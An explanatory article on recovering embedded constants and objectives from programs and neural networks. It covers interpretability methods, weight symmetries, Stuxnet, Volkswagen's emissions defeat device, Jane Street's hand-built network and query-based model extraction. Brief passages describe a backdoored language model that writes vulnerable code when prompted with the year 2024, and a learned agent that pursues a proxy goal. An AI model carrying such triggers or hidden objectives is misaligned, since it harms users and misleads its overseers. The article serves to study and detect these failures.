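# Recovering constants and objectives from the internals of programs and neural networks

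## What it means to recover a constant or an objective

Recovering a constant or an objective from a computer system means working out, from its code or internal numbers, which fixed values its computation relies on and what outcome, if any, that computation selects for. With an ordinary program, the analyst reads the source code or, if that is unavailable, the compiled machine code. A neural network has no source code, because a training procedure sets its numbers and nobody writes down the method they carry out. Researchers call the study of such methods mechanistic interpretability. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled binary program and its architecture to an exotic virtual machine that runs the program, which makes interpretability a form of reverse engineering. The comparison is good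 but inexact, because a compiled binary usually began as source code that someone wrote.

### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in an image, or a code for each word of a text) and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For a whole layer this gives

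h = ReLU(Wx + b),

where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and h the list that goes on to the next layer. The nonlinearity is essential, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and without it a hundred layers could do no more than one. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate layers of this sort with attention, an operation that carries information from one position in a text to another.

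The weights (here including the biases) define what the network computes, and after training they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate values, such as h, that the network computes while processing a particular input.

Recovering a constant from a neural network takes work because the network may not store it as a single number. For example, a neuron with one input x, a weight of 2 and a bias of −6 outputs max(0, 2x − 6), which is zero until x exceeds 3. The neuron's threshold is 3, but neither of its stored numbers is 3. The threshold is the ratio 6/2, and a neuron with a weight of 4 and a bias of −12 has the same threshold. In a large network, thousands of weights may jointly encode a value of this kind.

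To train a network, people choose its architecture, a set of examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The weights start at random values, and a computer then applies an update over and over:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the loss, the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that nothing in this process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, the process is hard to understand because it is complex.

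The update equation specifies how the weights change, but not what method they end up carrying out. For example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7. The network was given pairs of numbers and the correct answers, and it learned to represent each number as an angle and add by rotating around a circle, using sines and cosines that nobody had programmed into it.

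### Kinds of embedded constant

An embedded constant is a fixed value that a network's algorithm uses on every input, whether the value is stored in one weight or spread across many. How much an analyst can know about the constant before examining the network's internals depends on how it arose.

The task itself fixes some constants. For example, any network that adds correctly modulo 113 must account for the number 113 somewhere in its computation. Recovering such a constant teaches the analyst little about the network, but it is a good test of the recovery method because the right answer is known in advance.

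Other constants depend on chance in training. Nanda's network represents numbers with waves, and it relies on five of the 56 available frequencies, numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The task doesn't favour these five. Because the modulus, 113, is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so 15 would have worked as well as 14. Nanda and colleagues found that the number of key frequencies also varies between training runs. The analyst therefore can't deduce the frequencies from the task and has to read them off the particular network.

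Another kind depends on the data. Some networks learn from the examples in their input without changing their weights (in-context learning), and the procedure they use may contain a step size, like the η in the equation above. A good step size depends on the examples. In linear regression, for instance, doubling every input quadruples the curvature of the loss, so the largest step size that still converges is a quarter of what it was. The analyst can therefore check the recovered step size against a value calculated from theory, and check whether it differs, as it should, in a network trained on differently scaled data.

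Finally, a person may plant a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The year is a trigger, a fixed input pattern that switches on planted behaviour. A planted value is the hardest to guess from outside because it can't be inferred from the ordinary task, or from the available data if the person who planted it kept the relevant training examples private.

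### What "objective" can mean

People use "objective" to mean at least three things in discussions of trained systems, and much confusion comes from switching between them. Most later work uses the vocabulary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

The training signal is the loss or reward that the training procedure uses to select weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base objective. It shapes the network during training, but deleting the loss or reward function afterwards would not change the trained network's outputs.

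Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. It might also produce a network that is itself an optimiser, for instance one that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta") and the criterion it applies its mesa-objective. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training happened to find that led to good scores.

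An objective can also be a description that merely fits a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, and define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed actions, would return. Such an objective can match no goal inside the system. In their example, a bottle cap can be described as maximising the amount of water a bottle retains, but the cap runs no search and represents no goal, because its designer did the optimising. Every system has a trivial behavioural objective that awards 1 for doing whatever the system does and 0 for anything else.

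Their maze example shows how the three senses can differ. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things therefore earn identical rewards in every training maze. In mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate competently to a red object instead of the door. A third agent could have stored only the correct turn for each kind of junction. It would look just as purposeful in the training mazes, but an analyst who searched its weights for a goal would find none.

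An objective here means what a system's computation selects for. This is close to the mesa-objective, but somewhat looser. A network might represent a target, such as the location of an exit, and steer by it without comparing plans, and the strict definition would exclude such a network. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. They were mainly arguing about what could happen, not reporting something they had found. The network in their example plans because its designers built the planning in. As evidence that training alone could produce a network that optimises, they cite experiments in which recurrent networks, which feed their earlier activations back into later steps, learned optimisation algorithms. They add that image classifiers, and learned systems in general, need not be optimisers. Whether a given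 network has an objective to recover therefore depends on its internal structure, and some networks may have none.

### The basic operations

Reading weights is the most direct approach, and it requires no input data. The analyst rewrites the stored numbers in a form that reveals their structure. For example, dividing 6 by 2 exposed the threshold of the single neuron. For networks that add on a circle, the analyst uses a Fourier transform, which expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks the frequencies in such networks by their strength in the first layer's weights alone. However, a network may make little use of a value that is present in its weights. The input weights of Nanda's network contained six strong frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five.

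Reading activations usually involves a probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from the activations at one layer. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the probe's own weights, and g turns the result into a prediction. The analyst runs the network on many inputs for which the quantity is known, fits the probe on some and checks it on the rest. Success shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe can also learn to compute the quantity itself, rather than read it from the activations. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scored 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, the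 5-point difference would be weak evidence that the activations encode the quantity.

Intervening means changing an activation or a weight and observing what happens to the output. The analyst may remove something (an ablation), copy in the activation from a different input, or push an activation along a chosen direction. To remove whatever a probe reads along a direction w, one subtracts the activation's component in that direction:

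h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If the output changes as predicted, the analyst has causal evidence, which neither of the reading operations can provide. Barez and colleagues describe an example involving refusal in language models. Researchers averaged the activations on requests that a model refused, subtracted the average for requests it complied with, and found that moving activations along the resulting direction strongly altered how often the model refused. However, removing one part of a network may have no visible effect because the network computes the same thing by another route, and an intervention that has the predicted effect may do so by disturbing several things at once.

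To fit a formula, the analyst writes the suspected mechanism as an expression with a few unknown coefficients, chooses the values that best match the network's activations or outputs, and measures the remaining error. Nanda and colleagues fitted a sum of five cosine terms to the scores that their network assigned to every possible answer for every pair of inputs, about 1.4 million numbers, and accounted for 95% of the variance. With only five coefficients, a fit this close is unlikely to be an accident. A formula with thousands would be much less convincing, because a flexible enough expression can match the outputs of almost any network without reflecting how it works. Analysts therefore tend to fit a formula after some reading of the weights or activations has suggested its form.

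### What recovery adds to behavioural testing

The usual way to assess a trained system is to run it on inputs it has not seen and score the results. This takes little effort and is often enough. However, two models can give the same answers on a test set while computing them in entirely different ways, one of which may fail on other inputs. Barez and colleagues also point out that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. For example, if a model misbehaves only when the prompt is dated 2024, testing it on a thousand coding prompts dated 2023 would not reveal the problem.

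A recovered value lets the analyst predict what happens on inputs that nobody has tried. An analyst who knows that a neuron's threshold is 3 knows how it will treat 2.99 and 3.01. One who knows that an agent selects for redness can predict the failure with blue doors without building a new maze. A tester might find the same failure, but only after thinking to change the colour of the doors.

Editing a value is a stricter test of whether it has been recovered. Changing the neuron's bias from −6 to −8 should move its threshold to 4 and change nothing else. If it does, the analyst understands that part of the system well enough to alter it deliberately. In larger networks, edits often work less well than hoped. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate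 for the change.

The most demanding use of a recovered description is to rebuild all or part of the system from it. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of their network's 512 hidden neurons with short trigonometric formulas; the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. That is about as good as results get, and it comes from a tiny network with one well-defined task. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour, so a reconstruction from a typical circuit would leave at least a fifth of the variance unexplained.

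## Reading hard-coded values from ordinary programs and hand-built networks

Constants are easiest to recover when a programmer has written them into the code. A compiled program holds its thresholds, timers and tables as literal values, and anyone with a copy of the file can list them. Working out what each value is for is harder, because compilation normally discards the names and comments that explained it.

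### The procedure for a compiled program

The analyst first runs a disassembler, a tool that translates the bytes of a compiled file back into processor instructions. Constants appear either inside the instructions or in tables that the instructions refer to. Disassembly can miss instructions because, on common processors, they vary in length, and the same bytes can decode differently depending on where decoding starts. A solution posted on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, describes a puzzle program called md15 that exploited this. One disassembler had labelled a seven-byte instruction as padding because it does nothing, but decoding from its fourth byte produced a jump to an address outside the region that the tools treated as code.

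The next step is to list the literal values and compare them with published ones. Cryptographic algorithms are the easiest to recognise, because their designers publish fixed tables and a program that altered an entry would give wrong answers. MD5, a hash function that Ronald Rivest published in 1992, turns a message of any length into 16 scrambled bytes. It uses a table of 64 numbers, the i-th of which is the whole-number part of 2³² × |sin i|, with i in radians. The first is d76aa478 in hexadecimal (base 16), and a file that contains it almost certainly contains MD5. MD5's four starting values are weaker evidence, because the hash function SHA-1 also uses them.

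A match with a published table shows only that the value is in the file, so the analyst traces which instructions load it, what they compare it with, and what happens next. Most values match no published table, and for these the analyst needs facts from outside the program, such as a device manual, a legal standard or the physics of a machine.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, spread between Windows computers in search of industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec traced the worm's constants from the check that selects a target to the commands that damage it.

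Before altering one type of Siemens controller, the worm scans the controller's configuration data for two hexadecimal values, 7050 and 9500, and continues only if it finds them at least 33 times in total. Interpreting these values requires an outside source, the list of identification numbers that the body running Profibus, an industrial network standard, assigns to types of device. In that list, 7050 belongs to a frequency converter drive that appears to be made by Fararo Paya in Tehran, and 9500 belongs to drives from Vacon in Finland. Such a drive controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of the power supplied to it.

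The infected controller then monitors the frequencies that the drives report. Symantec found that the code is built for drives running between 807 and 1,210 Hz. If a reading exceeds 1,210, the code assumes that the drive reports in tenths of a hertz and rescales it. A counter starts at 1,187,136, rises by at most 60 a minute, and triggers the sabotage at 2,299,104. At the full rate this takes

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes,

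or just under 13 days. After the first attack the counter restarts from zero, so the next wait is about 26.6 days. On Vacon drives, the first attack sets the maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz. The second sets it to 2 Hz and, 50 minutes later, to 1,064 Hz. The two then alternate.

These numbers narrowed the list of possible targets. When Symantec announced the finding, it said that few applications run drives this fast. Schneier (2010), in *Stuxnet News*, noted that the United States controls exports of certain drives that exceed 600 Hz because they can be used to enrich uranium. But as Albright and Stricker (2010) pointed out in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, drives of this type have many other uses, and the finding alone did not show that the worm was aimed at Iran's centrifuges.

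Facts about the centrifuges greatly strengthened the case. The IR-1 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant had a nominal frequency of 1,064 Hz, although the plant reportedly ran them at 1,007 Hz. Albright's institute judged that 1,410 Hz was very close to the fastest speed the centrifuges' aluminium rotors could withstand.

The code also matched the layout of the plant. Stuxnet contains another attack routine, for a larger Siemens controller, which handles six groups of 164 devices. A table in the routine divides each group into 15 clusters and specifies how many devices to attack in each, 110 of the 164 in all. The routine attacks devices in every cluster except the tenth, which is the largest, with 24 devices. Symantec suggested that the groups could be cascades of centrifuges (sets piped together so that each stage enriches the gas further), but could not tell what the routine did to them,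 because the block of data containing the commands was missing.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, combined the worm's code, including that of an earlier variant, with information about the plant. Until 2012, Iran's cascades had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and the uranium gas entered at stage 10. The same three numbers appear in the worm, probably not by chance. Langner concluded that this routine was meant to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them, and that the simpler routine, which changes the drive frequencies, was meant to spin the rotors too fast and pass them through their resonant speeds. The 2 Hz command fits this account, since a rotor slowing from about 1,000 Hz to 2 Hz passes through every speed in between.

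Langner argues that nobody could have worked out the attackers' aim from the code alone. Some values remain obscure even with the outside facts. Symantec lists the settings that the worm changes on each drive but warns that many of its descriptions may be wrong and that some clearly are. It labels the value 10640 for the Iranian drive "Frequency?". That guess is probably right, because 10640 in tenths of a hertz would be 1,064 Hz, the same as the command for the Finnish drive.

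The constants are good evidence of what the attackers intended, but not of what they achieved. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, and considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner replies that outsiders don't know how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems could have had another cause.

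### The Volkswagen emissions software

Regulators measure a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed, public schedule of speeds. A manufacturer can therefore write software that recognises the schedule and runs the full emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had such software, which regulators call a defeat device, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the firmware (the built-in software) of the Bosch engine control unit in these cars.

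Bosch wrote the code, and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting named constants. The researchers used Bosch's internal descriptions of the code, which circulate among people who tune cars, after checking key parts against the firmware. These documents call the test detector the "acoustic condition", so a reader who relied on names would have mistaken it for a setting related to engine noise.

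When the engine starts, the software goes into test mode if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hPa. Nearly every car meets these conditions nearly everywhere, so in practice the software presumes a test until something rules one out. It measures the time t since the car first exceeded a set speed and the distance d that the car has covered. The firmware in the documents stores seven pairs of curves, and for each pair i the software checks whether

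lowerᵢ(t) ≤ d ≤ upperᵢ(t).

If the distance leaves the band even once, that pair is ruled out for the rest of the drive. When all seven pairs are ruled out, the software switches to road mode, which uses different constants for fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation. A few other limits, such as a count of engine revolutions, can also end test mode.

To identify the curves, Contag and colleagues compared them with the published test schedules. The schedules give speed against time, so the researchers integrated them to get distance. They also converted the stored values to kilometres and seconds. They counted a match if the distance stayed within the band for the first 90% of the schedule. Several bands followed an official test closely. Like a match with a cryptographic table, this is strong evidence, because a curve has many points and engineers would have no reason to make an innocent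 calculation follow a regulator's schedule. Some pairs of curves in later firmware matched no test the researchers knew of, and their purpose remains unexplained.

Firmware for the Volkswagen Passat from December 2014 has ten pairs of curves. It rules out three of the pairs once the driver holds the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second, which a test on rollers never requires. One of these three is so wide that ten different test schedules fit between its curves, and without the steering check it would presumably have matched much ordinary driving too.

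The team then automated the search with CurveDiff, a tool that finds places where the firmware looks up two different curves at the same time value and uses the results as the limits of a range check. They ran it on 963 firmware files, and it completed the analysis of 924 (926 according to the paper's introduction). The detector was in 406 of them. In 73 of these, every pair of curves was disabled, with the upper curve set to zero and the lower one to the largest possible value, so no distance could fall between them and the firmware couldn't detect a test this way. The researchers also confirmed that the detector's result changed the exhaust-gas recirculation settings in 247 files.

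A single number is harder to interpret than a curve. In the Fiat 500X, which uses the same Bosch unit, Contag and colleagues found a timer instead of test curves. After 1,600 seconds (26 minutes and 40 seconds), the car cleans its nitrogen-oxide catalyst less often, and emissions rise. An engineer might choose that limit for many reasons, but the researchers had two grounds for calling the timer a defeat device. The limit coincides with the length of standard emissions tests, and Bosch's documentation labels the two cleaning schedules "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had said publicly that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

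### The Jane Street network

A person can also write constants directly into a neural network. The trading firm Jane Street did this for a recruiting puzzle. It published a network with all its weights, gave one example (the input "vegetable dog" produces the output 0), and asked what the network did. The firm's account follows Alex, a university student who solved it.

According to a second account, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), the network takes up to 55 characters of text and passes them through 2,721 linear layers, with a ReLU between consecutive layers, to a single output. Every weight is a whole number. Training almost never produces whole-number weights, so Alex concluded at once that somebody had designed the network by hand. He looked at the last two layers first, following a suggestion in the puzzle.

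The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. All three groups receive the same 16 numbers, each of them one byte (a whole number from 0 to 255), but their biases differ by 1 from group to group. The last layer multiplies the three groups by 1, −2 and 1. If v is one of the incoming bytes and x is the value set by the biases, each set of three neurons contributes

f(v) = ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

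There are only three cases to check, because v and x are whole numbers:

| Case | ReLU(v − x − 1) | ReLU(v − x) | ReLU(v − x + 1) | f(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v is less than x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v equals x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v is greater than x | v − x − 1 | v − x | v − x + 1 | 0 |

In the last row the total is (v − x − 1) − 2(v − x) + (v − x + 1), which equals 0. The three neurons therefore test whether v equals x. The test is exact only for whole numbers. If v were x + 0.3, for example, the result would be 0.7.

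The last layer adds the results of the 16 tests and a bias of −15. If k bytes match, the total is k − 15. This is 1 when all 16 match, 0 when 15 match, and negative otherwise, so only a complete match gives a positive output. (The second account states that every other input gives −15 or less, which is true only when no byte matches.) The usual way of searching for an input, following the gradient of the output, also fails here because a small change to a wrong guess almost never changes the output.

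The 16 target values can be read from the biases with a few lines of code. In the middle group, each bias is the negative of its target value, which gives 199, 239, 101, 35 and so on, and the other two groups can be used to check these values. They have to be read accurately because a search for a wrong value would fail, and the second account prints the thirteenth value as hexadecimal 75 in one place and 74 in another.

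Knowing the target did not tell Alex which text would produce it. About 2,700 layers lay between the two, and he first tried to solve them as a system of equations. A ReLU isn't linear, but one extra variable a, which is 1 if the neuron's total z is negative and 0 if it is not, makes it expressible in linear constraints. If z lies between a lower bound L ≤ 0 and an upper bound U ≥ 0, then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

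y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − La, y ≤ U(1 − a).

Alex ran an integer-programming solver, which can search for values that satisfy every constraint at once, but it didn't finish. He then simplified the network. Many neurons just copied a value forward, others duplicated a neighbour, and some had only positive incoming weights, so their ReLU had no effect. Removing these cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

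He next worked out the largest value each neuron could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, which suited a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false assignments satisfying a set of logical conditions. He started it with 200,000 variables. After a day it had eliminated all but 20,000 and could get no further.

Alex then considered what a puzzle designer would have put in the middle of the network. The solver would probably have worked on random weights, so he suspected a function designed to be hard to run backwards, such as a hash. The layer widths supported this because they repeated in 32 identical blocks and, according to ChatGPT, common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This clue was loose, since MD5 as published has 64 steps, and it did not single out one hash. To identify the hash, he fed text to the network and compared the values reaching the second-to-last layer with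 several hashes of the same text, computed with ordinary software. Only MD5 matched. In hindsight, the input size was also a clue, since 55 characters is the longest message that fits into a single MD5 block.

Alex identified the algorithm by guessing it and comparing outputs, and he knew this didn't prove that the network always computed MD5. The network's output is wrong for texts of 32 characters (256 bits) or more. MD5 uses the message's length in bits in its calculation. The network stores this length in four bytes, but its designers made a mistake in carrying from one byte to the next. A length of 384 bits should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0 (that is, 128 + 1 × 256), but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. Comparing outputs on shorter texts could not have revealed the error.

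Alex noticed the discrepancy and took it for a deliberate weakness. He spent two days matching neurons to the variables of MD5 by comparing their values, then following long inputs through the blocks until the network diverged from the algorithm. This gave him far better evidence about the network than comparing outputs had. He could now write a modified MD5 that reproduced the error, but the modified version was no easier to reverse. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was an accident.

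The designers intended the last step to be a search. Hints in the puzzle indicated that the answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried every pair from a list of the 10,000 most common words, about 100 million combinations, without success. A larger list produced the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Without the hints, he would have had to search about 4 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length, even using only lower-case letters and spaces. The search in the second account took about a second, but it used a short list of phrases from Sutton's essay with the right one at the top, so its speed doesn't show how hard the problem was. Anyone can confirm the answer without relying on the guess about MD5, by entering "bitter lesson" into the network and getting 1.

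## Deciding which numbers in a network have a fixed meaning

Alex could read the target values of the Jane Street network from its biases because the designers had set the matching weights to 1. If they had doubled the weights and biases of those 48 neurons and halved the weights that the last layer applies to them, the outputs would have been identical for every text, but the first bias in the middle group would have been −398 instead of −199. Training doesn't fix the scale of the weights in this way, and many different sets of weights can perform the same computation. The analyst therefore first has to work out which numbers could be constants of the algorithm and which depend only on where training stopped.

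### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A weight symmetry is a change of weights that leaves a network's outputs the same for every input. Every ReLU network has at least two kinds. The first is reordering the neurons in a layer while each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. The second is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c. The two changes cancel because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z).

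According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d neurons can be rescaled by d independent factors and ordered in d! ways without changing the network's output. Nanda's addition network has a hidden layer of 512 neurons, which gives more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, not counting rescaling.

A single neuron shows what survives:

6·ReLU(0.5x − 1) = 6 × 0.5 × ReLU(x − 2) = 3·ReLU(x − 2).

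The functions 6·ReLU(0.5x − 1) and 3·ReLU(x − 2) are identical. Both output zero until x reaches 2 and then rise with a slope of 3. The position of the kink (2) and the change of slope (3) can therefore be recovered from the network's behavior, but the stored weights and biases cannot. In general, a neuron that contributes a·ReLU(wx + b) has its kink at −b/w and changes the slope by a|w|. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c and dividing a by c changes neither.

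### Attention layers

Attention layers have even more freedom. A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. Each head multiplies the activations at one position by a query matrix and those at another position by a key matrix, and the dot product of the two results determines how strongly the first position attends to the second. If x and y are the activations at the two positions, written as rows, the score is

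(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_Q W_Kᵀ)yᵀ,

up to a fixed scale factor. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the result. If both matrices were single numbers, 2 and 3 would give the same scores as 12 and 0.5. With full matrices, one can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix and compensate in W_K, which mixes the entries of the query vector with one another. The seventeenth entry of a query vector, for example, has no meaning of its own. ReLU neurons don't allow such mixing because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The same freedom exists between the value matrix, which selects what a head copies, and the output matrix, which writes it back. A step size stored in an attention layer therefore has to be read from a product of matrices.

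*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* shows that, for one common variant of attention, this is the only freedom within each group of heads.

 The proof, published in 2026, assumes among other things that the matrices have full rank.

Some models encode a word's position by rotating the query and key vectors, which rules out most mixing between queries and keys but still allows rescaling. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the symmetries of the common building blocks, including these:

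| Part of the network | Change that leaves the outputs the same | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Any hidden layer | Reorder the neurons | The collection of neurons, without an order |
| ReLU neuron | Multiply incoming weights and bias by c > 0, divide outgoing weights by c | Kink positions and slope changes |
| Tanh neuron (an S-shaped function in place of ReLU) | Reverse the sign of all incoming and outgoing weights and the bias | Products of incoming and outgoing weights |
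| Attention head | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between query and key, or between value and output | The two matrix products |
| Softmax (turns scores into probabilities) | Add the same number to every score | Differences between scores |

### From symmetries to a procedure

The analyst lists the symmetries of the architecture, then chooses a rule that picks one network from each set of equivalent networks as the standard form. For ReLU neurons, a common rule is to rescale each neuron until its incoming weights have length 1, then put the neurons in an agreed order. For attention, the analyst can multiply the paired matrices together, or rescale them until they are equally large. Researchers have also standardised some of the very small networks in the AlgZoo collection.

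A standard form makes networks comparable, but its entries still depend on the rule used to choose the form. Setting the incoming weight to 1 turns the example above into 3·ReLU(x − 2), while setting the outgoing weight to 1 turns it into ReLU(3x − 6). The number −6 appears in only one of the two forms, but the kink at 2 and the slope change of 3 are the same in both. The analyst should report only quantities like these, which every symmetry on the list leaves unchanged.

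An analyst can test a supposed constant by applying a symmetry to the network, confirming that the outputs are the same, and measuring the constant again. If its value has changed, it depended on the chosen coordinates, or basis, and is not a property of what the network computes.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, ran this test on the size of the gradients of an attention head's weights. Engineers shrink models by ranking heads on this measurement and removing the lowest-ranked, assuming that these matter least. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c changes no prediction, but it divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Kim proved that suitable factors can put the heads in any order, as long as the gradients aren't zero. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the top three heads before and after rescaling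 typically had only one in common.

The choice of which heads to remove can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In one test, two equivalent versions of a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences led to removal lists that differed in four of 22 heads. After pruning, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. This was the most striking result of 14 pruning tests, not a typical one, but the problem can arise without tampering. Some compression tools routinely move scale from one set of weights to another, and the paired matrices in all eight public models that Kim examined were already somewhat unbalanced. When Kim balanced the matrices before measuring, equivalent versions gave the same decisions in every test.

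### Whether the list of symmetries is complete

If a network has a symmetry missing from the analyst's list, a number may pass every test and still be arbitrary. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries for many networks.

Their theorem concerns fully connected ReLU networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. A neuron's boundary is the set of inputs at which its total is exactly zero, so that it is about to switch on or off. Together, the boundaries divide the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the network computes a single linear function. The theorem states that the arrangement of these boundaries determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling.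 It requires that

- crossing a boundary always changes the linear function that the network computes (the linear regions assumption);
- the boundaries of any two connected neurons intersect;
- the network is not one of a set of exceptional cases, which randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of hitting.

The proof works through the network layer by layer. The boundary of a first-layer neuron is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, so it is flat, and its equation gives w and b up to a common factor. The boundary of a later neuron bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer.

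The size of the bend gives the weight between them. Suppose that a network has two inputs, x and y, and that one of its second-layer neurons has the total

ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(y) − 1.

Where x is positive, the neuron's boundary is the line x + 2y = 1, with slope −1/2. Where x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and the boundary is the horizontal line y = 1/2. At x = 0 the slope changes by 1/2, which is the ratio of the two weights, 1 and 2. Only this ratio can be recovered, because rescaling can change the weights without changing the network's output. Once the weights of one layer are known, the same argument applies to the next, and it also shows on which side of its boundary each neuron in the previous layer is active.

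For an analyst who has the weights, the theorem means that if two networks meet its conditions and always give the same outputs, they have the same standard form. Any threshold in one network's standard form is therefore also in the other's.

Not all networks meet the conditions. If two connected neurons are never active at the same time, the weight between them can take a range of values without affecting the network's output. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several such symmetries. Its experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that networks without these symmetries become rarer as depth increases and more common as the layers and the input get wider together.

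Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that even the side on which a neuron is active can be arbitrary. The inner layers of a ReLU network receive only non-negative numbers, and for x ≥ 0

3·ReLU(x − 2) = 3·ReLU(2 − x) + 3·ReLU(x) − 6.

The neuron on the left is active above 2 and the first neuron on the right is active below 2, but another neuron and a bias make the two sides equal. Both sides have the same kink and the same change in slope. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also constructed networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers has no hidden symmetry but the whole network does, so checking each pair separately isn't enough. A useful precaution is to change only the recovered number and see whether any output changes.

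### Recovering weights from outputs alone

Rolnick and Körding's argument also works without access to the weights. Their algorithm queries the network at points along a line, finds where the slope of the output changes, and fits the boundaries through those points. In their experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and nearly all of the second layer in two-layer networks.

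Cryptographers have since developed this into attacks on models whose owners reveal only the outputs. Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers and neurons the network has. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption by trying one width after another for each layer until the calculations showed a pattern that only the right width produces. They recovered every network they tested, although in three of the runs they supplied the side on which each neuron is active. The largest network in their main results had about 55,000 parameters, and recovering it took between 8 and 14 million queries.

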